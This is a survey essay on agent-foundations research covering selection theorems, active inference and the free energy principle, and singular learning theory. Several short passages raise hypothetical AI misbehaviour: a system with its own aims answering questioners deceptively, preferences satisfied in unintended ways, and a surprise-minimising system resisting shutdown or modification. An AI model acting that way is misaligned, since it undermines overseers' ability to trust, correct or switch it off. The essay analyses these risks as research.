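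Nayebi's results also cover agents that can't see the whole state of their environment. Bets at even odds then show only which outcome the agent treats as more likely, as with the rain ticket that always costs 50 cents. Varying the price shows how likely the agent treats each outcome as being. With ten prices and no shortfall, the agent's choices reveal its predictions to within about 0.05 on average, and a shortfall of 1% raises that error to 0.15. Nayebi also proves that such agents need memory. If two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent that stores them identically will get at least one of the bets wrong.

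One of Nayebi's corollaries resembles the universality hypothesis about natural abstractions. If two agents do nearly perfectly on the same family of bets, and neither remembers more than it needs, their memories must be the same except for labelling. Both conditions are strong. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test. He is less cautious when he compares variables that track which kind of task is under way to "functional primitives of emotion", since the proof shows only that an agent must be able to tell two kinds of task apart when they call for opposite bets.

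*World Models in Pieces* (2026) drops the assumption that general agents are equally good at everything. It associates each transition with a set of goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. An agent that does well on those goals must have information about that transition, even if it does very badly on other goals. This fits trained systems better, since they tend to model some parts of their environment well and others hardly at all.

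### The agent structure problem

All these theorems start from an agent's behavior. Wentworth also wants to know whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one, with separable parts such as a model of the world, a goal and a process that searches for good actions.

The standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that lists the best action for every possible combination of observation history and goal. A system that reads its actions from this table would behave exactly like an ideal planner, but it would never plan, and no part of it would represent a goal or a probability.

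The lookup table also satisfies the assumptions of the theorem about general agents. Richens and colleagues define an agent as a map from histories and goals to actions, and the table is such a map. Their procedure would recover the sticky door's probability of opening as easily from the table as from a planner. They claim that a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it for planning or knows it in any deeper sense. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly warns that the original theorem, Wentworth's first repair and the paper's own result help to describe agent-like behaviour but reveal nothing about structure.

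The obvious reason to exclude the table is its size. In an environment with 20 states, there are 20⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 states, or about 10⁶⁵, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. A planner for the same environment with 5 actions needs only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities and a planning method. No physical process could build the table, and no training process could fill it in case by case. Anyone who did fill it in would also need to know which actions were best, so some of the structure missing from the table might be in its maker.

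This leaves many possible systems between the table and the planner. A system made of thousands of overlapping rules of thumb could be far smaller than the table and still have no separate model or goal. To rule out such systems, someone would have to prove that any system below a certain size that performs well enough across enough environments must have agent-like parts, and none of the theorems described here proves this.

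Wentworth's second repair comes closest because it limits what a regulator stores. But his proof assumes that the regulator has a separate memory between its early observations and its later actions, and it doesn't show that the regulator contains goals or a search process. Nayebi's memory theorem instead shows the minimum that an agent must distinguish. A table that records the complete history satisfies the theorem because it distinguishes everything.

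Richens and Everitt cite a different kind of evidence, which comes from looking inside a trained system. Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they edited it, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board. This supports the claim that the network contains and uses a model of the game, which its predicted moves alone couldn't establish. However, the evidence covers only one component of a network trained on one small environment.

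The structure may also exist only in an observer's description. Leonard Savage's theorem allows an observer to assign beliefs and a utility function to anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to do the same for a policy that chooses at random, which doesn't require a world model. Their own theorem avoids this problem because it recovers the environment's true probabilities, which an observer couldn't obtain by redescribing random behaviour.

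The worry is stronger for simpler systems. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without an internal model. They argue that an observer can still interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates, although the beliefs may be trivial. On this view, the model comes partly from the observer, which makes the theorem very general but less useful to someone looking for a model inside a machine.

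### From ideal selection to real training

A theorem about the best strategies describes real agents only if some process finds those strategies. Wentworth states this condition for the coherence theorems, which require a rich enough set of strategies and a selection process able to find the better ones. Evolution can select only among the variants that arise, and training may settle on a solution that is good but not the best. A real process can also be far from its long-run limit, as with the all-in bettors who are still rich after 20 bets.

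This objection applies less to the theorems about world models. They assume a level of performance, which people can measure, and don't depend on how the agent reached it. The 2026 versions also cover agents that perform well only on average or only at some tasks. The remaining idealisation is mostly in the environment, which is modelled as a finite list of states with fixed probabilities. That is a good description of a board game but a poor one of an office.

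A more important gap for alignment is that the proof assumes the agent competently pursues whatever goal the questioner gives it. Richens and colleagues hope people will extract world models from capable AI systems and use them to check whether the systems' plans are safe. But a system with its own aims might answer the questions in whatever way suited those aims, and its choices would then reveal little about the environment. The guarantee is therefore strongest for systems that already do what people ask, at least during the questioning.

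### Evidence for the four tests

Wentworth opens his 2021 post by asking what the type signature of an agent is. Richens and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether flexible, goal-directed behaviour requires a world model, and they list "theories of agency" among the subjects their result supports.

**Rigor.** The papers from 2024 to 2026 state their assumptions and prove their main claims. Wentworth proved his corrected version of the good regulator theorem under some simplifying assumptions, but the probabilistic version of his committee result is still a conjecture. The agent structure problem has no general theorem yet.

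Wentworth expects that good enough selection theorems would go most of the way towards solving the hardest parts of alignment. Richens and colleagues describe a more specific approach, which is to recover a world model from an agent's choices and then use that model to check the agent's plans. They have carried out the first step in a toy environment.

**Community.** The programme began on LessWrong. A reviewer of *Selection Theorems* there called the programme the most promising line of research with an "agent foundations" flavour. The two strongest theorems came from Google DeepMind. The second appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and its impact statement describes the goal as advancing machine learning. Both DeepMind papers cite Wentworth, though for his criticism of the good regulator theorem. They present their results as contributions to long-running debates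 in AI about causal reasoning and world models.

The later papers connect the two groups. Nayebi, of Carnegie Mellon University, calls his results selection theorems and credits Wentworth with the idea. Cifuentes, who works in Altair's group, Dovetail, extends the DeepMind theorem with funding from the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

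## Active inference

Researchers working on selection theorems try to prove that a capable agent must contain a model of its environment, whereas active inference researchers assume such a model and use it to explain perception, learning and action. On their account, an organism constantly predicts what it will sense. In his AXRP interview, Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems made up of people and AIs, describes someone who predicts that they will soon be holding a cup of tea. When they notice that they aren't holding it, they can drop the prediction or reach for the cup. Kulveit says neuroscientists now largely accept that brains predict their sensory inputs, but still disagree about whether the same mechanism guides action.

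Active inference is a method for modelling or building agents. People often confuse it with the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced about twenty years ago. The principle is a claim about any system that persists, including a bacterium and perhaps a rock. Whether that claim is true doesn't determine how useful the method is.

### Variational free energy

Suppose an agent can't see the state *s* of its surroundings but receives an observation *o*. It has a model P, which gives a probability for each state and for each observation in that state, and a current belief Q(s). Its variational free energy is

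F = −ln P(o) + D[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)].

The first term is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the observation had a low probability under the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief is from the posterior it would reach by applying Bayes' rule exactly. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the belief matches that posterior, so free energy is never less than surprise.

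The agent would need P(o) to calculate surprise directly, which means adding up the probability of the observation over every possible state. That is usually impractical. But Bayes' rule gives P(s | o) = P(o | s)P(s)/P(o), and substituting this into the gap makes the two P(o) terms cancel:

F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E[ln P(o | s)],

where E is an average over the agent's belief Q. The agent already has everything in this version. It can lower F by finding a belief that explains the observation well without moving further than necessary from what it believed before.

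For example, an animal might think there is a 0.5 chance of food nearby. It would notice a smell with probability 0.9 if there were food and 0.2 if there weren't, so the overall probability of a smell is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If it notices the smell, the surprise is −ln 0.55 ≈ 0.60 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The correct posterior probability of food is 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82.

| Belief that food is present | Surprise | Gap | Free energy |
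|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| 0.82 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.68 |

As the animal's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.82, free energy falls from 0.86 to 0.60. If the belief rises past 0.82, free energy increases again. No belief can bring free energy below 0.60, because that is the surprise of the smell, which is fixed once the animal has noticed it. To have less surprising observations in future, the animal has to act, for example by moving to a place where its predictions are more reliable.

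### Choosing a plan

An agent comparing plans doesn't yet know what it will observe, so it has to average over the possibilities. It scores each plan π by its expected free energy. Wen (2025), in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, gives a common form:

G(π) = −E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))] − E[ln P(o | C)].

The first average is the information the agent expects to gain, measured by how far the new observations would move its beliefs. The second measures how well the expected observations match the agent's preferences, which are represented by a probability distribution C that gives high probability to observations the agent strongly prefers. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest G.

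Suppose the animal can visit one of two bushes. The familiar bush provides a meal 60% of the time, and the animal has nothing left to learn about that bush. The unfamiliar bush is equally likely to be rich, providing a meal 90% of the time, or poor, providing one 20% of the time. The animal's preferences assign probability 0.9 to a meal and 0.1 to no meal.

| | Familiar bush | Unfamiliar bush |
|---|---|---|
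| Chance of a meal | 60% | 55% |
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.28 |
| Cost from preferences, −E[ln P(o given C)] | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| Expected free energy | 0.98 | 0.82 |

The animal tries the unfamiliar bush because it will learn something there, even though it is slightly less likely to eat. If it were hungrier, and its preferences gave a meal probability 0.999, the familiar bush would score 2.76 and the unfamiliar one 2.83, so it would go where it is more likely to eat. The same formula produces both curiosity and the pursuit of food, whereas designers of other learning systems often add a separate bonus for exploration.

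### Wanting and expecting

An agent that only tried to predict well would have no reason to eat. Kulveit says that by default it would explore a little and then make its environment more predictable. The usual solution is to give it some predictions that never change, called fixed priors. For instance, evolution may have fixed people's prediction that their bodies will be warm. Someone who gets cold can't learn to expect it, so the prediction error remains until they warm up. People learn to predict that they will wear a sweater outside on cold days, and this prediction makes them pick one up before leaving.

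Daniel Filan, interviewing Kulveit, asked what happens if someone predicts that they will see a cup and there is a picture of one beside them. They could make the prediction come true by looking at the picture. An agent could cheat this way if it predicted only the sight of a cup, but not if it also predicted the cup's weight and warmth. Designing an active inference system therefore poses much the same problem as designing a reward, because a carelessly specified preference can be satisfied in the wrong way.

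Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, has a more basic objection. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), he points out that people can want something without expecting it, and expect something without wanting it. He considers this deeply incompatible with the foundations of active inference. The objection does count against describing goals as simply beliefs about the future, but the formula for G avoids it by using separate distributions for what the agent expects and what it prefers. The animal at the unfamiliar bush prefers a meal with "probability" 0.9 but expects one with probability 0.55. This separation makes the theory less distinctive, though, because ln P(o | C) then acts as an ordinary reward.

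### Markov blankets and the edge of an agent

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) explain the principle by asking what things must do, given that they exist. This reverses the question many biologists ask, which is what things must do in order to exist. Their argument has roughly four steps.

1. They describe the world by an equation in which each state changes through a regular flow plus random noise.
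2. They assume that the system settles into a long-run pattern, so that each state has a stable probability. A living body, for example, is nearly always close to its normal temperature. For the pattern to last, the flow must counteract the noise by carrying the system back towards probable, unsurprising states. It may also circulate among equally probable states.
3. They divide the states into internal states μ, external states η and a Markov blanket *b* between them. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the internal states don't directly influence, and active states, which the external states don't directly influence.
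4. For each state of the blanket, they pair the average or most likely internal state with the probabilities of the external states. The internal state can then be read as a belief about the outside, and its movement as a reduction of free energy.

The defining condition of a Markov blanket is

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) · p(η | b).

This is the mediation condition for natural latents, with the blanket in place of Λ. Once the blanket is known, the inside gives no further information about the outside. In a bacterium, the cell surface can serve as the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it as the active states. In an animal, the sensory states are roughly the sense organs and the active states are roughly the muscles.

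Markov blankets appeal to anyone who wants a theory of agents because they might show where an agent ends. Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, and a blanket would provide them. In the comments on *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, a defender of the approach asks whether his brain ends at the base of his skull, at his fingertips or at the items he has arranged on his desk. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, leaves this question to the designer, who chooses what counts as a sensor or an action. But Byrnes thinks the same example shows that the boundary is arbitrary and that there is nothing to define.

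Even a good boundary wouldn't distinguish agents from other things. Another commenter, who supports the theory, accepts that under the free energy principle a rock "learns" about its environment, because its temperature reflects the temperature around it. The principle therefore applies to things in general, and researchers have to add something to pick out agents. Active inference, for example, adds beliefs about the future and a way to choose between plans.

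### Errors in the derivation

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, checked Friston's 2013 derivation step by step. They first found that papers on the principle had used two different definitions of a Markov blanket. One requires that the inside and outside never affect each other directly. The other is the statistical condition in the equation above. They give examples with four variables to show that neither definition implies the other.

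The two sides of a wall can be correlated even if they never affected each other directly. For example, a sound might pass through the wall and disturb things on both sides. Once the wall is still, its present state gives no sign of the sound, but the two sides are still correlated because the same sound disturbed both.

The second problem is that the central claim, the free energy lemma, is false as originally stated, as Biehl and colleagues prove with a counterexample. According to the lemma, every such system has a belief, encoded by its internal states, for which the system moves as if it were reducing free energy.

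They also show that the belief can be badly wrong even where the lemma holds. Free energy is surprise plus a gap. If the gap stays constant as the system moves, free energy rises and falls exactly as surprise does, however large the gap is. Friston had argued that the gap must be zero because the system's movement doesn't change it, but a constant gap could have any size, so the system need not appear to have worked out the truth about its surroundings.

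Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, reply that some of these observations are correct but none undermines the principle. They now require both blanket conditions together, and say the principle applies only where a blanket arises from sparse coupling, meaning that no state is influenced by all the others. They admit that early versions didn't make this explicit. They respond to the objection about the size of the gap by saying that inference can be approximate. This is a weak reply to a proof that the gap has no upper limit, because an approximation can't be arbitrarily bad and still count as inference. Newer versions avoid the counterexamples by linking beliefs to the most likely internal state instead of the actual one. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different theory. They add that the most likely internal state depends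 entirely on the blanket, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the inside.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) then examined how many systems meet the repaired conditions. They studied the simplest suitable class, linear systems whose parts affect each other only weakly. The conditions held for a very narrow set of these systems, in which the agent and the environment affect each other symmetrically. Living things rarely have this symmetry with their environment. For example, a fish reacts to the sea in many ways that the sea doesn't react to the fish.

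Aguilera and colleagues also found that the principle may be uninformative even about a system that does qualify. It describes the system's average direction of movement across all the occasions when the blanket is in a given state, but the path of any one system also depends on its history. They compare this to evolution, where a population might maximise fitness on average, but that can't be used to predict what a particular animal will do next. In one of their examples, the system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it.

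Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accept the calculations. They blame misleading notation in an earlier paper for the impression that the average movement of a system is the same as the movement of its average. They say the principle never depended on this and doesn't settle whether systems really minimise free energy or can merely be described as if they did. This reply protects the principle from the criticism but gives up the claim that would have interested most people, that free energy explains why a system behaves as it does.

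Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues make a philosophical version of the same complaint in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for reasoning with a model. If a doctor knows the variables in a symptom's blanket, she can ignore the rest of the model when predicting that symptom. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets", and they call the supposed physical boundaries between agents and their environments "Friston blankets". The mathematics supports Pearl's use, but finding real boundaries in the world requires further philosophical assumptions. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, answer the related charge that users of the principle confuse their models with the systems they model. But if the blanket belongs only to the model, it can't by itself establish where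 an agent's boundary is.

None of this shows that active inference fails as a method. Biehl and colleagues state that their criticisms don't affect researchers who simply assume an agent that minimises expected free energy. Those researchers lose only the argument that every living thing must be such an agent.

### Whether the principle explains anything

Friston and colleagues call the free energy principle "(almost) tautological" and say that as mathematics it can't be falsified. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which lets a physicist calculate a ball's path once the details are filled in. Similarly, combining the free energy principle with a particular model of an animal's beliefs and preferences gives a theory that experiments can refute.

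Byrnes accepts that tautologies can be useful. His example is Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities. Anyone who tried to do without it would end up proving something very similar. He has not found the free energy principle similarly useful, and says he has yet to see a specific claim about the brain's algorithms that it made easier to understand.

Byrnes illustrates this with a thermostat. One can describe a thermostat as predicting that the room will stay at a constant temperature and then making the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the spring is sticky, or if two thermostats must both switch on before the heater starts. People who think of the thermostat as an ordinary feedback device can answer easily, but he bets that those who think of it as making predictions would struggle. He also thinks this use of "predict" hides an important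 difference between a thermostat and a weather-forecasting computer, which builds a model of the future.

Byrnes also argues that the brain needs at least partly different methods for learning to predict its sensory inputs and learning to act. After a failed prediction, the brain can learn from its senses what the right prediction would have been, but a failed action doesn't reveal which action would have succeeded. He argues that a single equation covering both could distract researchers from how each method works.

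A commenter replied that one could make similar complaints about Hamiltonian mechanics, a general physics framework that applies to both atoms and stars. Byrnes answered that nobody says stars burn hydrogen "as a consequence of Hamiltonian mechanics", whereas papers on free energy claim that organisms learn models of their environments in order to minimise it. An organism in a perfectly uniform environment would have nothing to learn, yet the free energy principle would still apply to it. This is a good reason to reject such claims when they rest on the principle alone. The selection theorems do better because they state what an agent must be able to do before it needs a model.

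In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Roman Leventov argues that active inference is useful because it is general. He says safety researchers need concepts that apply to many designs, since nobody knows how the first very capable AI systems will be built. He also says that active inference includes reinforcement learning as a special case, when the agent's observations are unambiguous, but that reinforcement learning does not include active inference.

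As evidence, he cites DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which Kagan and colleagues connected living neurons to a simulated version of the game Pong. The researchers used ideas from active inference to design the feedback, and reported that the neurons showed signs of learning within five minutes, unlike those in control conditions. In the comments on *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, a reader thought the neurons were only very slightly better and wondered whether the result was statistical spin. The reader also admitted not knowing enough neuroscience to tell whether the neurons might have been doing reinforcement learning instead. DishBrain can't test the free energy principle, which is supposed to hold however the neurons behave. It could support active inference only if rival theories predicted a different result.

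Leventov concedes that he finds the step from the free energy principle to active inference unconvincing, because the principle concerns beliefs about the present while an agent also needs beliefs about the future. He therefore treats active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. He also calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, since most minds can't combine all their beliefs into one consistent set of probabilities. But he thinks it may still be useful, as Newton's mechanics is.

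Byrnes has the stronger argument about the principle, but his case against using such theories for AI safety is weaker. He says if he understood a robot's algorithm well enough, he could answer any question about what it would do and wouldn't need a definition of its beliefs. That objection would apply to most agent foundations research, not only to active inference. It also assumes a level of understanding that nobody has of today's large neural networks. Without that understanding, general concepts of belief and preference might help, if someone can show how to find them in a real system.

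### Uses in alignment research

Kulveit brought these ideas into alignment research in a 2018 forum post on multi-agent minds. He combined the predictive account of the brain with the idea that a person's mind consists of many interacting parts, which may want different things. If that is right, it isn't clear whether an AI system should try to satisfy the separate parts, the decision they reach together, or what they would decide after more reflection. The question is valuable even if the brain doesn't minimise free energy, but Kulveit didn't test the theory behind it in the post.

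His later paper with colleagues, *Predictive Minds*, compares language models with active inference agents. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text but does nothing to change the text it will receive. After its release, its outputs affect the world because people post them online or act on them, and some of the results may end up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2023 that the main difference from a living agent was the lack of a fast loop from action to perception. Someone who moves a hand sees it move immediately, while the effects of a language model's words might not feed back until its successor was trained.

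Developers have since closed part of this loop. A language model working as an agent runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next within seconds, although it usually doesn't learn permanently from the result while in use. This faster feedback is making Kulveit's comparison easier to test. Researchers could check whether models with faster feedback begin to act in ways that make their surroundings more predictable, as active inference would suggest. The paper was a conceptual analysis and included no such experiment.

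Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue many of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Leventov proposed treating it as the minimisation of expected free energy over a long future. The formula for expected free energy partly supports this, because its information term gives an agent a reason to learn about its environment whatever its preferences are. But it has no term for survival or resources, so an agent will seek them only if they help it obtain the observations it prefers. Someone would still have to prove that they usually do, and Leventov offered neither a proof nor an experiment. He also wasn't sure that advanced AI systems would have to be active inference agents.

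A commenter under Byrnes's post suggested a way to build a safer system. Developers would record how people act in some area and what results they get, then train a system to reproduce both. They would then train a second system to produce somewhat better results with the same pattern of actions. A system asked to end world hunger would then have no reason to do anything drastic. Byrnes replied that most human actions, such as thinking through a problem, are invisible, and that innovation requires doing things outside the usual pattern. The commenter did not report trying the method.

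Wen's proposal, from IBM, is the most detailed of these. Active inference models usually store beliefs and preferences as tables of numbers, which are hard to read and become unmanageable for complex tasks. Wen would have a language model write them in ordinary sentences instead. Each agent would have statements about what it expects to observe, how its actions change things, what it prefers and what it believes at the start. The agents would form layers, with human values in the outermost layer and preferences passed inwards. People could read the system's beliefs and correct them.

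This would help only if the sentences controlled what the system did. A language model can write one reason for an action and act on another, and the design doesn't rule this out. Wen also suggests that the system check itself by interpreting free energy in two ways, as surprise plus a gap and as the version without P(o), until the interpretations agree. But the two versions are algebraically equal, so the animal in the food example would get 0.60 from both even if it were completely wrong about how often food smells. The check would therefore reveal faulty reasoning but not a faulty model.

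Wen also claims that a drive to minimise surprise makes a system more willing to accept correction. The drive could just as easily make it less willing, since a system that expects to continue its work might find being switched off or modified very surprising. The effect depends on the preferences people give the system. Wen proposes testing the design on a set of abstract visual puzzles but does not report results.

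### Engineering in 2026

De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, argues for using active inference in robots. He observes that a team of toddlers would probably beat the world's best humanoid robot football team, and thinks engineers could learn from how brains handle movement. In his design, a robot's model is a network of small parts. Each part updates its beliefs when new information arrives and passes the result to its neighbours. The robot can stop the calculation at any moment and act on the best answer so far, which is useful if a ball is approaching or the battery is low. Under certain conditions, a team of these robots can also be described as one larger agent.

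These are sensible reasons to try the method, but they don't show that it works better than others. De Vries says he doesn't compare it with existing methods on any benchmark, and he uses the football team to illustrate the design.

Some of the theory's main advocates have a commercial interest in it. Friston and Maxwell Ramstead list the research laboratory of VERSES, a company developing AI based on active inference, among their affiliations. This is a reason to want independent tests of any claim that the company's systems learn faster or are safer than others, but not to doubt the mathematics, which anyone can check.

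### How active inference bears on the four tests

Active inference researchers ask how an agent perceives, learns and chooses, and what its goals consist of. The free energy principle covers a much wider class of things than agents. The commenter who defended it said its purpose was to find a good definition of an agent, or of any other thing, that fits known physics. Kulveit hopes for "something like physics of agency".

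**Rigor.** Variational and expected free energy have exact definitions, and the identity that relates free energy to surprise is easy to prove. The general free energy principle is less rigorous. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by a mathematician who had worked with Friston, says the principle was still "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations when the research began, and sets out to supply them. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), a tutorial, warns that dense writing in the main papers has often caused confusion, and devotes a long appendix to assumptions and unresolved debates. Kulveit compares the theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists had several formulations and didn't yet know which were equivalent. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* calls the principle fundamentally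 unscientific and says it presents ordinary feedback control under a new name.

Kulveit, Leventov and Wen each describe how active inference could help with an alignment problem. None of their proposals has yet led to a tested method for making an AI system safer.

**Community.** Active inference began in neuroscience, and much of the central work comes from University College London. Aguilera and colleagues found that the number of papers on the free energy principle was doubling every three or four years up to 2020, so the field would be large even without AI safety researchers. Most of the people who developed it came to it through an interest in brains and living things, but Kulveit and Leventov took it up because they were concerned about AI. Kulveit had earlier worked on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and both discuss active inference on the same forums as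 other agent foundations researchers.

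## Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, that describes how models with redundant parameters learn from data. Unlike active inference, it does not assume an agent with beliefs, preferences and a way of choosing between plans. Some alignment researchers study it because training produces the AI systems they worry about. The dispute over whether it counts as agent foundations is therefore mostly about whether a theory of learning with no concept of an agent can be a theory of agency.

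### Models with redundant parameters

A statistical model has parameters, which are numbers adjusted to fit data. In the straight line y = a + bx, changing *a* or *b* always changes the line. In y = abx, a tiny neural network in which one weight feeds into another, different parameters can give the same function. The settings a = 2, b = 3 and a = 1, b = 6 both give y = 6x, as does every other pair whose product is 6, so the predictions alone can't identify the pair.

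Statisticians call the first model regular and the second singular. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) gives the usual definition, under which a model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite. The second condition means roughly that a small change to the parameters in any direction noticeably changes the predictions. A model that breaks either condition is singular.

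Neural networks break both. In many networks, doubling all the weights leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. So does swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights. If the weights leading out of a unit are zero, the weights leading in can take any value. This last redundancy is the most interesting because it depends on what the network has learned. A network that solves its task with a few units can have much more of it than a network that needs every unit.

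With enough data, a Bayesian learner's beliefs about a regular model's parameters approach a bell curve around the single best setting. This result fails for singular models, which may have no single best setting. Watanabe replaced it with results from algebraic geometry, which can handle best settings that form curves, surfaces and crossings.

### The learning coefficient

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. Suppose we accept any parameter setting whose loss is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, the volume of acceptable settings shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient.

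Suppose a model has one weight *w*, whose best value is 0. If the loss is w², a setting is acceptable when |w| is below ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, a setting is acceptable when |w| is below ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

| Tolerance ε | Width of the acceptable range, loss w² | Width of the acceptable range, loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

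The second valley has a flatter floor, so more of it remains acceptable as the tolerance tightens. Wang and Murfet describe λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify a setting half as far from the truth. This is half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. In a regular model with *d* parameters, the loss grows like w² in every direction, so λ is d/2. The model y = abx has two weights, but near a solution with ab = 6 only one direction changes the predictions, so λ is 1/2 instead of 1. The learning coefficient λ therefore works as a count of effective parameters, with flatter directions counting for less.

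### Bayesian free energy and sudden changes

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all parameter settings and shifts it towards those that predicted the data well. To compare two regions of parameter space, such as one with a crude solution and one with a more accurate solution, we add up the probability that the settings in each region give to the training data, weighted by each setting's initial probability. The negative logarithm of this total is the region's Bayesian free energy, and the learner favours the region where it is lowest. Bayesian free energy is different from the variational free energy of active inference, and is closer to what that theory calls surprise, with the whole training set as the observation.

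Watanabe showed that for *n* data points, the leading terms are

F ≈ nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss at the region's best setting and λ is the learning coefficient there. The first term is easy to understand, since every data point adds to the cost of predicting badly. The second comes from the volume. After *n* data points, settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the best have become implausible. The volume of those that survive is about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that is λ ln n.

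Suppose an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a crude one, but a coefficient 5 higher. With n data points, its advantage in accuracy is 0.01n and its penalty for complexity is 5 ln n. The two are equal when n/ln n = 500, at roughly 4,200 data points.

| Data points | Advantage in accuracy | Penalty for complexity | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for the crude solution |
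| 3,000 | 30 | 40.0 | 23,000 to 1 for the crude solution |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the crude solution |
| 5,000 | 50 | 42.6 | 1,700 to 1 for the accurate solution |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | About 10²³ to 1 for the accurate solution |

Nearly all of the learner's confidence moves from one solution to the other between 3,000 and 5,000 data points, although only the amount of data has changed. Researchers call this a Bayesian phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. The exact crossing point is less certain than the table suggests, because the formula leaves out smaller terms that depend partly on the learner's starting beliefs. If those terms favoured the crude solution by 3, the crossing would come about 340 data points later.

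When two solutions have the same loss, only their coefficients matter, and a difference of 1 in λ gives odds of about *n* to 1 for the simpler solution. A Bayesian learner can therefore strongly prefer one of two solutions that fit the training data equally well. This worries people who can only check an AI system by its behaviour in training.

### Measuring a real network

Mathematicians know the exact coefficient for only a few kinds of network, such as those in which every layer is linear. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives a formula for an upper bound for three-layer networks whose activation functions are smooth enough. For anything like a language model, researchers have to estimate the coefficient by sampling.

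They use the local learning coefficient, which describes the neighbourhood of one trained network instead of the whole parameter space. Starting from the trained weights w*, a program takes many small steps. Each step moves the weights downhill on a random batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls them slightly back towards w*. The program then averages the loss over all the places it visited and computes

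λ̂ = nβ (average loss − loss at w*),

where β is a setting that controls how far the weights wander, often 1/ln n. For a single weight with loss w², and ignoring the pull, the average loss is 1/(2nβ), so the formula returns 1/2. For w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the formula returns 1/4. In a large network, nobody has the right answer to compare with the estimate.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found a serious problem with this procedure. In a language model with a billion parameters, the usual settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the program was no longer exploring the neighbourhood of the trained network. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected little except the pull. An estimate can still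 follow real changes during training, but these results make it doubtful that the numbers from large models are learning coefficients in Watanabe's sense.

### How the theory reached alignment research

The theory came to alignment through Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and others who organised a summit on singular learning theory and AI alignment in 2023. Watanabe gave the keynote lecture. The organisers then published a research agenda called developmental interpretability, named after developmental biology, which tries to understand an adult organism by following its growth from an embryo. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions for the transitions to be a good way to organise the study of the finished network. If dangerous abilities also formed this way, researchers watching for transitions might notice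 one as it happened and stop the training.

In late October 2023 the group announced Timaeus, a research organisation devoted to this programme. Jesse Hoogland, one of its leaders, listed the main uncertainties in *Timaeus's First Four Months* (2024), including whether the theory was useful in deep learning at all.

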